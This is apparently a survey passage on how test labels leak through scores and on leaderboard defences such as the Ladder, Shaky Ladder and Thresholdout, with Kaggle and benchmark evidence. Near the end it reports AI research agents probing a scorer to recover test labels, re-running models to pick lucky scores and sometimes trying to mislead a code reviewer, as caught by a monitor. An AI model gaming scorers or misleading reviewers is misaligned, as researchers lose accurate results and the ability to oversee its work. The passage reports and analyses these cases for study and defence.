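An attacker without a scoring interface may still have access to a model trained on the labels. This is a different problem because the attacker sees the model's predictions but never how they compare with the true labels. Exact recovery is usually impossible, and much of what the attacker learns may come from general patterns in the data rather than from the private labels.

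*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) explains why labels can need separate protection. In a recommendation system, the label may record what a user chose, while the other information is public or harmless. A developer can drop a sensitive input but cannot train the model in the usual way without labels. Labels are also especially vulnerable to memorization because they directly affect the loss that training is meant to reduce.

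In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied the simplest attack on a trained model, in which the attacker knows the inputs and takes the model's predictions on them as the labels. Even under strong label privacy (ε = 0.1), the attack recovered 96.2 percent of the training labels on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for one training method, and 86.9 percent on CIFAR-10 for another variant.

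These figures reflect the models' ability to recognize digits and objects and don't mean that the models leaked their labels. Their accuracy on new images was 97.0 and 87.6 percent, slightly higher than on the training images, and the attacker could have labeled the training images equally well with a model trained on other data. Both training methods also used prior knowledge of which labels were likely. Without it, the same algorithm reached only about 21 and 16 percent at that ε.

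Wu and colleagues proved that label differential privacy cannot limit the raw accuracy of an attack, because the inputs alone may determine the labels. What it limits is the attacker's advantage over the best guesses that someone could make from the inputs without seeing any output that depends on the labels. If the labels are independent given the inputs, the advantage is at most

1 − 2/(1 + e^ε).

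This bound is 5 percentage points for ε = 0.1, 46 for ε = 1 and 76 for ε = 2. For two equally likely classes, the true maximum is half the bound. With ε = 1, an attacker who would otherwise be right 50 percent of the time can reach at most 73 percent, the same accuracy that randomized response allows. The bound applies to any release that meets the definition, including a series of scores, provided that ε covers the whole series.

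Privacy more clearly worsened predictions on real advertising data. Wu and colleagues trained models to predict clicks using a sample of one million records from the advertising company Criteo. About 97 percent of the ads received no click, so predicting the same small click probability for every ad gave a log-loss of 0.135. Without privacy, the best models reached 0.123. With ε of 2 or less, none of the private training methods beat the constant prediction. The attack still got about 97 percent of the labels right by predicting almost no clicks, but its advantage was negative when Wu and colleagues gave clicks and non-clicks equal total weight.

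Auditors check whether a real system is as private as claimed by measuring how well an attack works against it. Earlier audits often required planting artificial records in the training data. Kalemaj and colleagues avoid this by running a test after training. For each record, the attacker receives either the true training label or a substitute generated by another model, such as an earlier version of the same one, and guesses which it is. An attacker with no information about the training labels would be right half the time if the substitutes are realistic. The test can overstate leakage if the substitutes are poor, or understate it if the attack is weak. On Criteo and CIFAR-10, this method measured similar levels of memorization to audits that change the training data.

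Busa-Fekete and colleagues make a similar comparison with prior knowledge, but their measure requires the probability of each possible output given a label. This probability is easy to calculate for randomized response but very hard to calculate for a large trained model.

### Scores shared in federated learning

In federated learning, several parties train or test a model together without pooling their data. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people. An advertising platform might know which ads each user saw, while the advertisers know who bought something. To test a joint model, the platform needs a score that depends on the advertisers' private labels.

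Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning*, note that most research on label leaks in this setting had studied training, not evaluation. For a simple loss, each advertiser can send its average loss to the platform, which combines the averages. Each advertiser is then returning a score computed on its own labels, so a platform that can steer the predictions can use the log-loss attacks.

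AUC needs more coordination, because it depends on how all the predictions rank together. The advertisers send their predictions to the platform, which returns each one's rank, starting from 0 for the lowest. If rᵢ is the rank of example i and T is the number of positives,

AUC = (Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ − T(T − 1)/2)/(T(n − T)).

Each advertiser therefore only has to report how many positive examples it has and the sum of their ranks. Without noise, a dishonest platform could return the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in place of the real ranks, and the sum would reveal the label behind every prediction. In Sun and colleagues' method, the advertisers shuffle their predictions, which makes it harder to connect a label to a person. To protect the labels, they also either randomize them before computing the sums or add Laplace noise to the sums in proportion to the largest rank they received.

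A companion paper compares similar methods for the horizontal version, in which each party holds complete records for different people. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DPAUC*, used 458,407 Criteo test records, about 26 percent of them positive. The true AUC after the first round of training was 0.749. With ε = 1, they obtained these averages and standard deviations over 100 runs:

| Method | Reported AUC |
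|---|---|
| Labels randomized once, scores corrected | 0.750 ± 0.002 |
| Laplace noise, 10 parties | 0.748 ± 0.002 |
| Laplace noise, 1,000 parties | 0.726 ± 0.015 |

The Laplace method is less accurate with many parties because each party reports four counts at 100 thresholds, so each count gets only 1/400 of the total ε. The noise on a count therefore has a scale of 400, while each of the 1,000 parties has only about 458 records. Every new evaluation also uses more of the privacy budget, whereas the parties can reuse randomized labels as often as they like.

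Randomizing the labels did not prevent every leak in this setting. Sun and colleagues found that the counts could expose the model's predictions and that 79 of the 100 records with the highest predictions were positive. Adding Laplace noise with ε = 10 to the predictions reduced the measured AUC from 0.749 to 0.695. This leak comes from how well the model predicts the labels, so it would remain even if the host released no AUC.

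Labels can also leak during training. *LEA* (2026) lists attacks that infer them from gradients, which are used to adjust a model's parameters, or from how the model changes as it trains. Adding noise to the evaluation scores does not protect against these attacks.

*ZKP-FedEval* (2025) proposes that each party use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that its evaluation loss meets a threshold. Each reply carries at most one bit, so recovering 4,000 arbitrary binary labels would take at least 4,000 replies. The proof guarantees that the bit is correct, but someone can still choose predictions that make the bit depend on a single label.

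## Leaderboards that answer only when a submission improves

A host can reveal new scores less often instead of making every reply less reliable with noise. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 together with their voting attack, reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the participant's previous best. An attacker who submits random lists therefore mostly gets back a score they already have.

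### The rule

The host chooses a margin η, such as 0.01, and stores each participant's best reported score. When a submission arrives, the host:

1. computes its accuracy on the scored labels;
2. checks whether this exceeds the stored score by more than η;
3. if it does, rounds the accuracy to the nearest multiple of η, then reports and stores the result;
4. if it doesn't, reports the stored score again.

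Here is a run with 4,000 labels and a margin of 0.01:

| Submission | Accuracy | Stored score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7030 | none | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.7090 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.7145 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.7120 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.7260 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The participant can't tell that the second submission was better than the first, or that the fourth was worse than the third.

A margin of 0.01 is 40 correct answers here, so changing one prediction usually has no visible effect. An attacker can still work just below the threshold, where one more correct answer triggers a new score, as with rounded accuracy. But each new score raises the threshold by at least 40 correct answers, and the stored score never falls, so the attacker can cross a threshold at most about 100 times.

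### Counting the possible replies

Blum and Hardt's guarantee comes from counting transcripts, the sequences of replies that a participant could receive. To describe a transcript, it is enough to list the rounds in which the score rose and the new score each time. Since there are at most about 1/η rises, k queries reveal no more than

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η)

bits. For a margin of 0.01 and 1,000 queries, that is 102 · 18.6, or about 1,900 bits. Exact accuracy on 4,000 labels can reveal up to 11.97 bits per query, or about 12,000 in total.

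The true limit is even lower, at most about 480 bits for 1,000 queries. This comes from counting the possible sequences of 1,000 scores, given that the scores never fall and each has 101 possible values. Recovering 4,000 arbitrary binary labels takes 4,000 bits, so 1,000 queries from one account cannot do it. Even a million queries would reveal only about 1,470 bits.

The rest of the proof turns this count into a limit on overfitting, much as a cap on leaked bits limits partial recovery. If the replies reveal at most B bits, a fixed strategy can lead to at most 2ᴮ different next submissions, and the usual bound for submissions chosen in advance covers all of them at once. Except with probability δ, the test accuracy of each one is within

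√((B · ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

of its accuracy on fresh data. The reported score can be off by a further η because of the margin and rounding.

A smaller margin makes scores more precise but lets the leaderboard release more of them. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 queries, the direct count gives the best guarantee at a margin of about 0.05. The reported best score is then within about 0.16 of the true one with 95 percent probability. This guarantee is weak, because a majority attack with 1,000 queries inflates the score on an ordinary leaderboard by about the same amount.

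The guarantee improves as the test grows. With a suitable margin, Blum and Hardt bound the error by a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can reach order √(k/n). They also proved that no leaderboard can do better than order √(log k / n), even if participants fix all their submissions in advance. The proof imagines k classifiers that are all right half the time, except for one that is slightly better. An accurate leaderboard would reveal which one it is, but n examples can't identify it unless its advantage is at least of this order. For 4,000 labels and 1,000 queries, leaving out constants, the three expressions come to 0.16, 0.5 and 0.04.

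### Tests on random labels and real submissions

In their experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that calculates the required margin from the submissions. It compares a new submission with the previous best, example by example, and requires the gain to exceed one standard error of the difference. This means the net gain in correct answers must exceed roughly the square root of the number of predictions that differ. If 400 predictions differ, the new submission needs a net gain of more than 20, and if 40 differ, it needs at least 7.

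They tested this version in the simulated contest with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them scored. They changed the voting attack to use only the lists that set a record, because most lists now got no new score. The final score stayed within the range expected for the best of k random lists. Each record makes the next one less likely, so 1,000 random lists set only seven or eight records even without a margin. The best of 1,000 such lists scores about 52.6 percent on 4,000 labels, while the majority vote on an ordinary leaderboard reaches about 66 percent.

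Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten of the public leaderboard, only the fifth, sixth and seventh entries changed order, and in the private ranking the sixth and eighth swapped places. The differences were smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the scores. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but not that it would have improved this one.

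### Separate accounts

The Ladder stores one best score per participant, so someone with several accounts gets fresh feedback on each. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, extended the error bound to M accounts and found that it grows to order

(M · log k / n)^(1/3).

Using eight times as many accounts therefore doubles the bound. If every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder gives the same feedback as an ordinary leaderboard, apart from rounding. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels, a voting attack of this kind raised the score from 50 to about 80 percent within 1,000 submissions.

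Contest rules usually forbid extra accounts, and hosts disqualify people they catch using them. Blum and Hardt also suggest a version that doesn't depend on enforcement. The host runs one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so a new submission has to beat the score stored for some place by the margin, whoever sent it. The feedback then depends on how many places the leaderboard shows.

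Showing only ranks doesn't solve the problem. Zheng showed that exact ranks can reveal whether one submission has one more correct answer than another, and that a person with two accounts can use this to reach a perfect score. The host should therefore derive ranks from the rounded scores and show equal scores as ties.

### Small tests and small steps

The margin protects labels only if a submission must get many more examples right to exceed it. On a test with 50 examples, correcting one prediction raises accuracy by 0.02, which exceeds a margin of 0.01. An attacker can make a small change, keep it if the reported score rises and undo it otherwise. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) studies this "step-forward" attack, which causes severe overfitting on small tests.

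The self-adjusting version has the same weakness on tests of any size. Zheng points out that a submission can differ from the previous best in only two labels. If both changes are right, the net gain is 2, which exceeds the required √2, so the host reports a new score. With a fixed margin of 0.01 on 4,000 labels, the same change would not produce a new score unless the submission was already at the edge of the margin.

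Neto and colleagues propose scoring each submission on a bootstrap sample, a random sample of the test examples drawn with replacement. With 50 examples and 70 percent accuracy, the score then has a standard deviation of 0.065, about three times the effect of one label. Hardt (2017) comments in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that resampling amounts to adding noise, which can help in practice, but that these methods have no proven error bound better than the Ladder's. The noise also averages out over many submissions, so the host still has to limit their number.

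### Keeping the feedback coming

The ordinary majority attack fails against the Ladder because random lists soon stop beating the previous best score. Hardt's "shifted majority attack" avoids this problem when part of the test is so easy that the attacker knows the answers. The attacker can hold back some of these correct answers at first and add them gradually, so that each new random list still beats the previous best. The replies then keep showing which random lists did well, and the attacker combines those lists by vote.

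The margin limits how many times the attacker can repeat this. If the attacker knows half of 4,000 labels, using them can raise the score by at most 0.5, which allows about 50 new scores at a margin of 0.01. A vote of 50 random lists would be right on about 55 percent of the 2,000 unknown labels, so the attack would add about 2.5 percentage points to the overall score.

The same reasoning explains the cube root in the error bound. With a margin η, the attacker can get about 1/η informative replies, and a vote of that many lists gains about √(1/(ηn)). A smaller margin increases this gain, while a larger one makes the reported score less precise. The two errors are equal when η is about n^(−1/3). Hardt calls a leaderboard "faithful" if any new score it reports is very likely to be close to the submission's actual test score, and he proved that no faithful leaderboard can have an error of smaller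 order than n^(−1/3). He counts both versions of the Ladder as faithful.

### The Shaky Ladder

To get a lower error, a leaderboard must sometimes report a score that isn't so close to the actual one. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise from a Laplace distribution at three points:

1. The host adds noise to the submission's accuracy before comparing it with the stored score.
2. The host also adds noise to the threshold that the submission has to pass.
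3. If the submission passes, the host reports its accuracy with new noise and changes the noise in the threshold. Otherwise, the host repeats the stored score.

Hardt's analysis uses differential privacy. Only a new score uses up a substantial part of the privacy budget, and the total cost grows with the square root of the number of new scores, not with the number of submissions. The resulting error is of order n^(−2/5), apart from logarithmic factors. The table leaves out those factors and all constants, so it shows only how the rules compare:

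| Rule | Order of the error | With 4,000 labels | Labels needed for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | n^(−1/3) | 0.063 | 1,000,000 |
| Shaky Ladder | n^(−2/5) | 0.036 | 100,000 |
| Lower bound for any leaderboard | n^(−1/2) | 0.016 | 10,000 |

Hardt tested the effect of noise by simulating the ordinary majority attack with different numbers of queries, 100 times for each setting. This attack stood in for the shifted attack, in which the number of useful replies depends on the margin. Noise with a standard deviation three times that of the random lists' own scores, or about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for 4,000 labels, removed most of the attacker's gain. Such noise makes good lists harder to tell from bad ones, which reduces the gain to about a third. Ten times as many useful replies would restore it, but the margin prevents the attacker from getting them.

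### Zheng's objection

Zheng doubts that the Ladder is worth the test data it requires. An error of 0.01 requires about a million test examples, since the number needed grows with the inverse cube of the error. Most competitions don't have that many, and an organizer with that many might do better to release them as training data. With the constants in Zheng's theorem, 1,000 submissions from one account would require about 15 million examples.

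Zheng concedes that the bound might be too pessimistic, because in 2015 no known attack caused that much error. Hardt later showed that the cube root is unavoidable for faithful leaderboards, although the constants may be much smaller than in the proof. A noisy leaderboard such as the Shaky Ladder can do better.

These leaderboards also give honest participants less information. Leading entries often differ by far less than a percentage point, and a leaderboard with a margin of 0.01 would show them as tied. Participants also couldn't use it to judge small improvements. Blum and Hardt wondered whether this might encourage better submissions by making participants aim for larger gains, but they didn't test the idea.

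The guarantee also assumes scores between 0 and 1. Log-loss clipped at 10⁻¹⁵ ranges up to 34.5, so a margin of 0.01 would allow about 3,450 improvements instead of 100. A host could avoid this by clipping more strongly or using a larger margin.

### Why a host can't answer everything accurately

The Ladder tracks only the best submission so far. A hardness result limits leaderboards that give an accurate score for every submission. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) consider a host that uses n examples to estimate population averages. They prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can keep its answers accurate for more than about n² adaptive queries. The attacker in this result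 knows the population but not which examples the host drew from it.

Their proofs use fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers designed to trace pirated copies. A distributor puts a different pattern of marks in each copy, so that if several buyers combine their copies, the distributor can still trace the result to at least one of them. In the attack, the host's examples take the place of the buyers. Each query assigns a mark of 0 or 1 to every possible example and asks for the average. The host can read only the marks on its own examples, because encryption hides the others, so its answers gradually reveal which examples it holds. The attacker can then submit a query whose average on those examples is far from its average in the population.

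For 4,000 examples, n² is 16 million, more queries than any ordinary contest receives. The result is also about the worst case, and the majority attack does damage with far fewer queries. The result mainly shows that no scoring rule can give accurate answers to unlimited adaptive queries. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note that methods for answering exponentially many queries exist but require an impractical amount of computation.

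Hardt found that the Ladder's easier task is still closely connected to answering arbitrary adaptive queries. Any leaderboard rule with an error well below n^(−2/5) could be converted into a better method than any known in 2017 for answering a small number of such queries. He conjectured that an error of n^(−1/2) is achievable, but because of this conversion, a stronger hardness result for adaptive queries could rule it out.

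### Several ways to be the best

Many current benchmarks have more than one score, which weakens the Ladder's protection. Suppose three models are tested on two tasks. Model A has error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, model B has 0.4 and 0.4, and model C has 0.9 and 0.1. A is best on the first task, C is best on the second, and B has the lowest average error, at 0.4 against 0.5 for the others. Each model is the best one for some users, so a leaderboard meant for all users has to release new information about all three.

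Allouah and Duchi proved that for any fixed number of criteria, the number of test examples required grows only with log k, as with the original Ladder. But it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. If users can weight the criteria as they like, then with on the order of log k criteria the host needs on the order of √k examples, as many as it would need to answer k arbitrary adaptive queries accurately. This holds even if the host names only the winner and publishes no scores. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, it takes about k criteria before the host needs that many examples.

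They also designed a Frontier Ladder, which stores a submission's results if they beat all stored results by a margin under at least one weighting. Like the Shaky Ladder, it adds noise to the comparison and to the stored results.

Their experiments with mixtures of two language models include a test of the margin. On HELM Capabilities, a benchmark with five tasks, they compared the usual record-only rules with versions that required an improvement of more than 0.5 percentage points. The table shows how often the attacker came first on the scored questions but not on the held-out ones:

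| Feedback | Any improvement counts | Margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the average score | 56.0% | 8.4% |
| Task scores of any submission that no earlier one matches or beats on every task | 93.2% | 66.8% |

The margin worked well when the leaderboard published a single average but much less well when it published separate task scores. Larger margins reduced the attacker's success further but can also hide real improvements.

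### Submission caps

Most competition hosts rely on simpler rules, such as a cap on submissions, which limits queries without changing the scores. With five submissions a day, a participant in a 60-day contest can make 300 queries. That is too few to guarantee recovery of 4,000 binary labels from exact accuracy, which takes at least 335, but a majority vote could still get about 59 percent of random labels right. A cap protects the labels less when the score is log-loss. If scores are reported to five decimals and predictions are clipped at 10⁻¹⁵, one query can reveal up to 13 labels, so 300 queries could reveal as many as 3,900.

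Submission caps apply to each account, so an attacker can get around them by using extra accounts, as with the Ladder. Zheng recommends combining the two rules. The cap then limits how many random lists an attacker can try, and the Ladder limits how many of those lists get a new score.

Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, let companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls for a strict limit on the number of variants per launch and a ban on withdrawing scores. Chatbot Arena has no fixed answer key to recover, but choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result in the same way.

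### A final ranking on unused labels

A host can also decide the result using labels that have never affected a reported score, as Kaggle does, so an attack like Whitehill's gives no advantage on them. This provides a much stronger statistical guarantee than the Ladder does. If 200 teams each submit one final entry and the host scores them on 8,000 unused examples, all 200 measured accuracies are within 2.4 percentage points of their true values with 95 percent probability.

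The final ranking can differ from the public one even without an attack. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports its author's submission record in a Kaggle contest. Their best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored 0.844 in public. Their best public scores were between 0.852 and 0.856, so choosing a final entry by public score alone would have missed the submission with the best private score.

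Separate labels don't make the public leaderboard accurate while the contest is running. Zheng argues that this still matters because inflated scores push honest entries down the ranking and tempt inexperienced participants to overfit. The separate labels also stop being a safeguard once the host has published scores on them and participants can respond, so a benchmark that stays open for years would need a new set for each round.

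### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method for analysts who want to check many results on the same holdout set, a part of the data kept back for testing. The analyst has full access to a training set but can use the holdout only through a procedure called Thresholdout. For each model, or any other quantity that is an average over examples, the procedure works as follows:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
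2. If the two differ by less than a slightly noisy threshold, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with added noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of queries can be exponential in the holdout size n, as long as fewer than about n² of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a later proposal for testing scientific hypotheses, identifies this quadratic limit on bad hypotheses as a weakness of the earlier method.

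In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the labels. An analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout was above 63 percent, although no classifier could truly exceed 50 percent. With Thresholdout, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The threshold in these tests was 0.04, lower than the proof requires.

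The Ladder reveals new information when a submission sets a record, whereas Thresholdout does so when a training result fails to hold up on the holdout set. Thresholdout therefore needs a training value to compare with, which a bare list of test labels doesn't provide. An attacker could deliberately submit models whose training and holdout results differ and get a noisy holdout score for each until the budget ran out. If all participants shared one budget, nobody else would then get further answers.

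### Use by hosts

Blum and Hardt ended their paper by suggesting a trial of the Ladder in a real competition. It is hard to find public evidence that any major host was using the Ladder, the Shaky Ladder or Thresholdout in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent examples are experiments, such as one in which Bertran and colleagues told AI agents only whether they had beaten their previous best. At least one data challenge has combined several simpler defenses. It allowed two scored submissions per leaderboard round, drew a new sample with replacement for each round, and scored the final entries on the remaining data.

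## What competitions, benchmarks and AI agents show in practice

Few cases of anyone recovering labels from scores have been documented outside research demonstrations. The clearest is from 2026, when AI agents working on a research problem used a scoring interface to find the labels of the test examples they were least sure about. The evidence for human competitors is mostly indirect and comes from comparing the scores participants saw during a contest with those they saw only afterwards.

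### Public and private scores on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compares public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 used accuracy, 40 used AUC, and the rest used log-loss, its multiclass version or a ranking score. Participants could respond only to their public scores, so a public score much better than the private one suggests that a submission had adapted to the public labels.

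Roelofs and colleagues plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy for each of the 34 accuracy contests. In 33 of them, the fitted line ran close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. They then looked only at the top tenth of submissions by public accuracy, where overfitting should be worst. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, the public scores of these submissions were about one percentage point higher than their private scores, at an accuracy of around 55 percent. In a similarly popular speech recognition contest, the private scores were about one point higher than the public ones.

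In the third test, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the gaps. They calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as each submission's, keeping its total number of mistakes fixed. In one of the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, the gaps roughly matched chance. In the other three, large gaps were more common than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, while teams' first submissions came closest to the chance pattern. These results are consistent with mild overfitting. But the Allstate contest had 198,856 test examples, so chance alone produces gaps of only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the test can detect differences too small to affect conclusions. Many submissions also came from similar models, which tend to share the same chance gaps because they were scored on the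 same division of the test set.

Averaged over all the submissions to a contest, the gap mostly fell between −2 and +2 points and was as often negative as positive. Five accuracy contests had larger gaps:

| Contest | Public and private examples | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 852 and 853 | Organizers put separate stretches of a time series in each part |
| DecMeg2014 (brain recordings) | 1,745 and 2,313 | Only seven people, divided by person |
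| PadhAI text detection, level 2 | 90 and 210 | Small test set |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 and 209 | Small test set |
| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 400 and 100 | Small test set |

In these five contests, the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Overfitting to the public labels would normally make it grow, so Roelofs and colleagues don't count these contests as cases of overfitting. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

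In one contest with a different metric, participants knew which examples were public because the host supplied them in a separate file. In another, on cancer genetics, a team found the test data and its labels on a public website, so nobody needed a scoring attack to get them. The host had to add a second stage with new data.

### Why the average gap can miss an attacker

The 120 contests include the cervical cancer screening contest in which Whitehill recovered every public label. Roelofs and colleagues list it among the exceptions and suggest that the two-stage release of the test set may be the cause. That may well be right for most of the submissions, but the explanation leaves out the known recovery of the labels.

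Averaging the gap over all submissions is a poor way to detect an attack because most of an attacker's submissions have no gap. In the majority attack with 400 random lists on 4,000 public binary labels, only the combined list shows a gap, of about 10 percentage points. The average over all 401 submissions is 0.025 percentage points, even if nobody else enters the contest. Lindström's design takes 852 submissions to recover every label, and the final submission that uses them has a gap of 50 percentage points, so the average is 0.06. A plot of all the submissions would show the final one far from the diagonal, but an attacker who knows the labels can reduce the gap by getting some of them wrong on purpose.

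Milder kinds of probing may leave no gap at all. If a participant submits the same probability u for every example, the log-loss depends only on π, the share of positives among the scored examples, and

π = (loss + ln(1 − u))/(ln(1 − u) − ln u).

With u = 0.3, a loss of 0.526 means that 20 percent of the examples are positive. Adjusting a model's probabilities to that share should improve its private score too, as long as the host split the examples at random. The public and private results then still agree, even though the participant has used a score to learn about the hidden labels.

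The advice on test size has a similar limitation, because even with 10,000 public labels, a majority vote of 1,000 random lists would get about 60 percent of the labels right. Very small tests are much more vulnerable. In the PadhAI contest, changing one answer at a time would reveal all 90 public labels in 301 submissions, even if the attacker didn't know which of the 300 examples were public. An attacker who did know would need only 37 submissions. Participants in that contest made 1,185 in total.

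So the meta-analysis is good evidence that ordinary participants, who tune models and watch the leaderboard, do little to make a test set of reasonable size less reliable. It can't show how many of them tried something else.

### Hidden benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Each Kaggle contest's rules set its submission limit. Some benchmarks for AI models now divide their hidden answers into two parts, as Kaggle does. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid.

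ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has acknowledged that repeated scoring can make a hidden test less reliable. After its 2024 contest, it wrote that its private set had only 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019. By then, participants had made on the order of 10,000 submissions, and ARC Prize saw "some risk of overfitting". It did not report that anyone had extracted an answer.

Picking the best of many submissions could by itself make that risk substantial. If 10,000 unrelated solvers each had a 40 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the best of them would score about 59 percent. Many real submissions are small changes to the same program, so they vary far less and the true effect must be smaller.

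Extracting answers from the scores would be harder than on an ordinary classification test, because a solver gets credit only for a completely correct grid, and a grid of ten by ten cells in ten colors has 10¹⁰⁰ possible fillings. An attacker with no idea of the answer would learn almost nothing from the scores. The difficulty depends, however, on how many answers remain plausible. If a solver could narrow each of 120 tasks to two candidate grids, one of them correct, and choose which to submit for each task, 46 exact scores would be enough to identify all 120 correct grids.

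*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes contests that use two separate sets of 120 tasks. Scores on a semi-private set appear on the leaderboard while a contest is running, and scores on a private set determine the final result. The maintainers also run the semi-private tasks through commercial AI services and accept that this carries some risk of leakage. To limit that risk, ARC Prize has agreements that bar the providers from keeping the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

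It also tracks the gap between scores on the public tasks, which anyone can study, and scores on the semi-private ones. A narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them. This signal is useful but imprecise, because it doesn't show whether answers leaked through a provider or were inferred from scores. The gap also narrows when models can solve nearly everything in both sets.

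The private testing on Chatbot Arena that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticized inflates scores purely through selection. If a company tests ten equally good variants of a model, the highest measured score is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high. The company learns which variant scored highest by chance, but it doesn't learn the answer to any question.

### Agents that used a scorer to find labels

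Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the one well-documented case of AI agents recovering labels through queries. They asked nine agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to find ways of training a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model produced. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' working environments. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, as often as it liked, and got back the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. With a for the accuracy of the submission,

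PGR = (a − a_weak)/(a_strong − a_weak),

where a_weak is the accuracy of the weak model and a_strong is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels.

Since both of those accuracies are fixed, PGR is accuracy on a different scale, and every attack on accuracy scores works on it unchanged. For example, if the test has 2,000 examples and the two accuracies are 20 points apart, one more correct answer raises PGR by 0.0025.

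The agents used the simplest of these attacks. They estimated their uncertainty about each test example and picked the five they were least sure about. For each, they submitted both possible labels without changing any other prediction, and the higher score showed which label was right.

Knowing five labels raises the score very little. If the agents would otherwise have guessed half of them correctly, they gain two or three correct answers, or about 0.006 in PGR on a test of the size assumed above. The agents' best result was 0.97, while two of the researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. But submissions were unlimited, so an agent could have continued past five labels. Wen and colleagues don't report how many agents did so or how many labels they obtained.

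The researchers found that capping submissions suppressed this and other exploits only when the cap was around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same exploits. Even ten submissions are enough to find five labels, which takes only six: one baseline and five that each make a single change. The tight cap probably worked because the agents needed those submissions for real experiments.

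Reporting only whether a submission beat the previous best would not have stopped them either, unless the host also required a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does.

None of the researchers had predicted the exploits. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, says the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the setup. Its examples are shortcuts on math and coding tasks, and it does not explain how anyone noticed the label probing.

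The method's performance on other datasets is a better reason to think that the main result did not come from extracted labels. The researchers took the best method the agents had developed on the chat dataset and applied it to two others. Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. Labels extracted from the chat test are useless on the other tests, so they can't account for these scores. The researchers did allow the method's settings to be adjusted on the new datasets, which leaves some room for choosing settings that happened to score well.

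The agents also found other ways to raise their scores, most of which did not involve inferring labels from the scorer's replies. On coding tasks, they determined whether a program was correct by running it against tests. On math tasks, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. They also trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next model. This last method exploits the scorer to select among submissions, but it doesn't identify any label.

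#### Taking away control of the predictions

In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner changed what the agents could submit. The agents developed training methods to make a model less prone to faults such as deception, then submitted a trained model for a separate evaluator to test. The agents never saw a test example and could not choose the answer to a particular question. A second AI model read the training code before the evaluator would score anything.

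Another monitor later searched the record of every run, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent re-ran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent copied the format of a benchmark into the training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one category. None of these categories involves working out test labels. Only one flagged method, a re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

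The bias from selecting the best of many scores is harder to remove than label recovery, and it affects honest work too. Chen and colleagues point out that their headline figures are too high because they are the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Their benchmarks averaged about 200 examples. If 150 models with unrelated errors each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best score on one benchmark of that size would be about nine points too high. Combining several benchmarks, as this study did, reduces the effect.

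#### Guessing a secret string

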